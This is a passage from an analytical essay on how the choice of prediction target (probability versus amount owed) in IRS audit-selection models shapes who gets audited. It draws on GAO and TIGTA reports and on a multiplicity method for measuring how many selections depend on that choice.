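Programme B looks much more accurate, but only because fewer people reply. If a fifth of those who didn't reply were compliant, the two programmes would audit the same number of compliant people. If two-fifths were, programme B would audit 30 compliant people and programme A only 22, the opposite of what the reported rates suggest.

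Default audits can also distort the training data. If unanswered letters are labeled "change", a model will learn to predict partly who owes money and partly who doesn't answer letters. GAO warns that the IRS, which uses past results to plan future audits, could be selecting too many returns that are likely to end in default. In a pilot, a new scoring model had a lower no-change rate, but a high share of the audits it selected ended in default.

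Non-response is more common among Black taxpayers. It may also be more common among people with low incomes, partly because they move more often and are less likely to have bank records to prove their income. Officials told GAO that earlier research did not suggest that many non-respondents were entitled to the EITC. They also estimated that non-response exaggerates noncompliance to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others. But they acknowledged that some non-respondents are probably eligible and that people who don't engage with the agency are hard to study.

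Counting dollars would not solve this problem. The IRS conducts most of these audits before it pays the refund, and it withholds the money if nobody answers. If the withheld money counts as revenue protected, an audit in which someone loses a $6,000 credit by not opening a letter looks like a large success. Under a magnitude target, the IRS would then give extra priority to similar people. GAO recommended calculating the no-change rate for all audits, for all except default audits, and for all except the defaults that closed for non-response.

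### Where the IRS did count dollars

The IRS did consider amounts at an earlier stage. Before it selects individual returns, it uses a planning tool to decide how many audits of each type to start each month, based on the credits people claim. Staff can set the tool to favour any of four objectives: more revenue, a lower no-change rate, faster audits or a higher response rate. Officials said they had chosen to maximise revenue in recent years.

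The agency therefore seems to have used both targets, planning the mix of audits by dollars and then ranking flagged returns by the chance that an audit would change them. This may have reduced the effect of the probability target, because people who claim the same credits are likely to have errors of more similar size. But error sizes can still vary within the EITC, because the maximum credit depends heavily on the number of children.

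Officials also said that different settings tend to produce similar plans. For example, a plan that only protects revenue resembles one that only minimises the time each audit takes. GAO takes this as a sign that the IRS could consider demographic equity without giving up much revenue. The similarity is weaker evidence that the choice between likelihood and amount is unimportant, because the officials' example does not involve the no-change rate, and limits on staff and available returns may leave the tool few options. Two plans can also contain the same number of audits of each type but select different people.

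The IRS used revenue as one measure in its pilot of the new scoring model, which GAO describes as measuring the extent of noncompliance "rather than just its presence". So GAO's reviewers recognised the distinction. The new model selected largely different returns from the old one, and the IRS expected it to reduce racial disparity. The agency began using the new model in 2024.

GAO recommended that the IRS use additional measures, such as revenue protected, to assess its automated selection. The IRS agreed but said it already reviewed both revenue and the no-change rate at its annual meeting. If so, the old system's reviewers had the information to notice that the system was finding many small errors, but they would still have needed to know what a model trained on amounts would find.

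They would also have needed to know whom such a model would select. GAO hoped that additional measures would help the IRS avoid introducing demographic bias, but in the simulated audits, predicting credit dollars produced a wider racial gap than predicting a yes-or-no outcome. GAO relied on the January 2023 version of that research, whose simpler account suggested the opposite. The recommendation may still be sensible, but the IRS can't assume that judging audits by revenue will make them fairer.

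GAO's web page for *Tax Enforcement* (2024) lists all six of the report's recommendations as open, with updates from January 2025. The IRS said then that it would present the three no-change rates at its June 2025 meeting and finish analyzing demographic inequity by September 2025. GAO planned to ask for documents showing that the reviews of revenue were sufficient.

### One pilot with two verdicts

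*The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, covers a different set of models. One would choose which individual returns to audit. In a pilot, it would have brought in more tax per auditor hour than the existing method, but with a higher no-change rate (the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed). Because of the mixed results, IRS managers had not decided whether to use it.

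The managers' hesitation is reasonable, because the two measures reflect different aims. But they could not determine from the measures alone whether the extra revenue was worth the extra fruitless audits, or who would face those audits. The only distributional issue TIGTA mentions is a Treasury instruction not to raise audit rates for households with incomes below $400,000. IRS researchers acknowledged that they would have to resolve the conflict with that instruction before using the model.

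The IRS trained the model on current returns without any audit results. It scores each return by how much the entries differ from its predictions, so its target was how unusual a return is, not the probability or size of a debt. Someone with unusually high but genuine medical expenses could therefore receive a high score. Reviewers of such a system have to ask whether unusual returns are a good guide to unpaid tax, as well as whether the agency wants to find the most likely debts or the largest.

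TIGTA recommended using audit results to refine the models. It came close to questioning the choice of target when it also suggested combining several models, one of which could estimate the additional tax an audit might bring in. IRS managers replied that they had already tested combinations of models and used them where appropriate, but it is unclear whether any of those models predict the amount owed.

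The inspectors also found that the IRS lacked sufficient processes for checking whether its new models, once in use, worked better than the old methods. The agency had run some tests before introducing the models, including pilots with random samples and comparisons with past audits. Managers agreed to set up procedures to measure performance, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance.

### What the paperwork records

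By March 2026, IRS policy required staff to document every AI system. According to GAO, the inventory entry includes the system's purpose and expected benefits. Before putting a system into use, staff must also record the type of model, its inputs and outputs, the data it uses and whether the data identify individuals.

Staff could complete all of this without revealing the choice of target. They could list a model's output as "a risk score from 0 to 1" and its benefit as "better audit selection" whether the model predicted any debt, a debt above $10,000, or the amount owed divided by some maximum. It would be more useful to ask staff explicitly what the label recorded and what would have to change for a case to get a different label.

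GAO also found that more than a quarter of the inventory's entries stated no expected benefit. The IRS measured each model's technical performance but not how much it helped the agency achieve its goals. A model could therefore predict its target well without anyone having recorded why the agency wanted that prediction.

One entry covered a model built to choose audits for research, which two other parts of the IRS now use to find noncompliance. GAO argued that each use needed its own entry because the benefits and risks could differ. IRS officials disagreed because the uses had a similar goal. A goal such as "choose returns for audit" is too general to determine what the model should predict. Researchers may want to learn about all taxpayers, while one audit team wants to find the largest debts and another wants to avoid auditing compliant people.

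The IRS had less capacity for review by then. It suspended central reviews of AI systems in March 2025 as federal guidance changed, and the team that oversees its use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff. In February 2026, the agency restored central review of some aspects of "high-impact" systems. A group that includes tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers now checks that staff have completed the required risk-management steps. GAO made eight recommendations, including one to measure what each system achieves, and lists all of them as open. It expected the IRS to respond in autumn 2026.

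The documents that companies publish about their models can also omit the choice of target. Model cards, which summarise a model for outsiders, usually cover its intended use, training data and performance, sometimes with results for different groups. Impact assessments focus on who might be harmed and how seriously. A developer could complete both documents for a model that predicts whether a debt exceeds $200 without mentioning that it could have used the same data to predict the dollar amount. Readers could see from the results by group who bears the model's errors, but they couldn't tell who would bear them if the model predicted dollars instead.

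For reinforcement learning, reviewers need to see the training rule as well as the rewards, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel differences in stakes that the rewards appear to include.

### Training both versions

For a more reliable review, the agency would build two models from the same records and features, one that predicts probability and one that predicts amounts. It would tune both enough to perform well and use each to select cases within the same budget. Reviewers could then compare the two lists.

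Suppose two models each select 1,000 people, and 400 people are on both lists. Any difference in results must come from the 600 people on each list who are not on the other.

| | Only on the probability list | Only on the magnitude list |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-income people | 500 | 150 |
| Higher-income people | 100 | 450 |
| Lower-income people who owe nothing | 25 | 30 |
| Higher-income people who owe nothing | 5 | 120 |
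| Tax recovered | $285,000 | $2,700,000 |

The magnitude target moves most of these checks to people with higher incomes. The agency checks fewer lower-income people but accepts weaker evidence against them, so more lower-income people who owe nothing face a check. A reviewer who saw only the incomes of the people selected would wrongly conclude that the magnitude target reduces checks on lower-income people who owe nothing.

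The definition of an error should not favour either target. For tax, a good definition is auditing someone who owes nothing, which is a mistake whether the agency wants to find likely debts or large ones. The agency could report how many such people it audits in each group, how many that is per 1,000 compliant members of the group, and how much tax it recovers. If some audits cost much more than others, it should also repeat the comparison with the budget set in money, because doing so reversed the magnitude target's advantage in the simulated audits.

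If both models learn from audits that record a debt when the taxpayer doesn't respond, both lists may contain the same mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it. The agency could train each model with and without these default audits, as IRS officials said they were planning to explore for their pilot models. It should test the models on randomly chosen cases where possible, so that earlier investigators' choices don't distort the results.

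Even a random sample may include too few of the relevant people. If 5 of 100 checks in a group find nothing, the true rate of such checks could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 percent. An agency that needs a more precise answer could audit people chosen at random from each side of the table, which would take far fewer audits than using both models in full.

The IRS already has random audits and staff who build models, so this test would require no new kind of data. Neither GAO nor TIGTA recommended it. CNAF, the French benefits agency, thought a similar test of a higher cutoff would be too much work, but a rough version needs only new labels. An agency can find out whom the alternative would select without putting it into use.

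### Counting the decisions that depend on the target

Two models with the same target can also select different people, for instance if they weight the same features slightly differently. Reviewers need to know how much the list varies between such models before they can attribute a change in it to the target. Watson-Daniels and colleagues developed a way to measure both effects. They use the term "multiplicity" for the extent to which equally reasonable models make different decisions about the same people.

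For a single target, they start with the linear model h₀ that has the lowest squared error, L. They then consider every linear model h that is almost as good:

L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε,

where ε is the extra error they are willing to accept. If there are κ places, a person is "flippable" when at least one of these models changes whether that person ranks in the top κ. The share of people who are flippable is called ambiguity.

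For several targets, the researchers fit a model to each, put the predictions ŷ on a common scale and combine them:

score = α₁ŷ₁ + α₂ŷ₂ + … + αₖŷₖ.

The weights α cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A person is flippable if some weights put them in the top κ and others leave them out. A quicker calculation first rules out people who could never reach the top κ, and then an optimisation program finds the best and worst possible rank for everyone else.

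Considering every combination matters because a mixture of the two targets can select someone whom neither would select alone. Suppose only one of three people can be selected, and their standardised scores for the probability of a debt and its expected size are 2 and 0 for A, 0 and 2 for B, and 1.5 and 1.5 for C. A ranks first by probability and B by expected size, but C ranks first when the two are weighted equally, with an average of 1.5 against 1 for A and B. Comparing only the two original lists would not show that C's selection also depends on the target.

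The researchers applied the method to a synthetic version of the hospital data from the study of racial bias in care management. Their three targets were total medical costs, avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of active chronic illnesses. Changing the weights on these targets made nearly 5 percent of patients flippable. When the researchers instead compared similar models of a single target, the share levelled off at slightly above 2 percent for total costs and just above 1 percent for chronic illnesses, even when they allowed more error. In this data set, the choice of target therefore mattered more than the choice of model.

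The exact size of the difference is uncertain. The formula the paper cites for a single target divides by the number of patients selected, while the one for several targets divides by all patients. If the researchers applied them as written, the gap in the number of people affected is even larger than it looks from the percentages.

As in the original study, the choice of target changed the racial mix of the selected patients more than it changed how well the models captured most outcomes. Among the 3 percent of patients each model rated riskiest, the Black share differed by more than ten percentage points between models.

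When the researchers selected the top 10 percent of patients, more than half of the places went to the same people whatever the weights. An organisation can defend selecting those people without settling which target is best. Reviewers could concentrate on the remaining places, which depend on a judgment about what the programme is for.

All three targets were amounts or counts, so the experiment did not directly test predicting probability against predicting magnitude. A tax office could adapt the method by combining a prediction of whether people owe with a prediction of how much. It would also have to add a measure of mistakes, because Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured who was selected but not false positive rates. They thought it unclear how to compare those rates when the right target is in dispute. The tax office can avoid much of that difficulty by counting people who owe nothing.

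The method can also find the weights that give a particular group the most or the fewest places. The researchers used it to raise the share of Black patients, by putting 95 percent of the weight on chronic illnesses and 5 percent on total costs. But an organisation could use the same calculation to reduce a group's share and then defend its chosen weights as one reasonable target among many. Outsiders could detect this only if the organisation also published the results for the targets it rejected.
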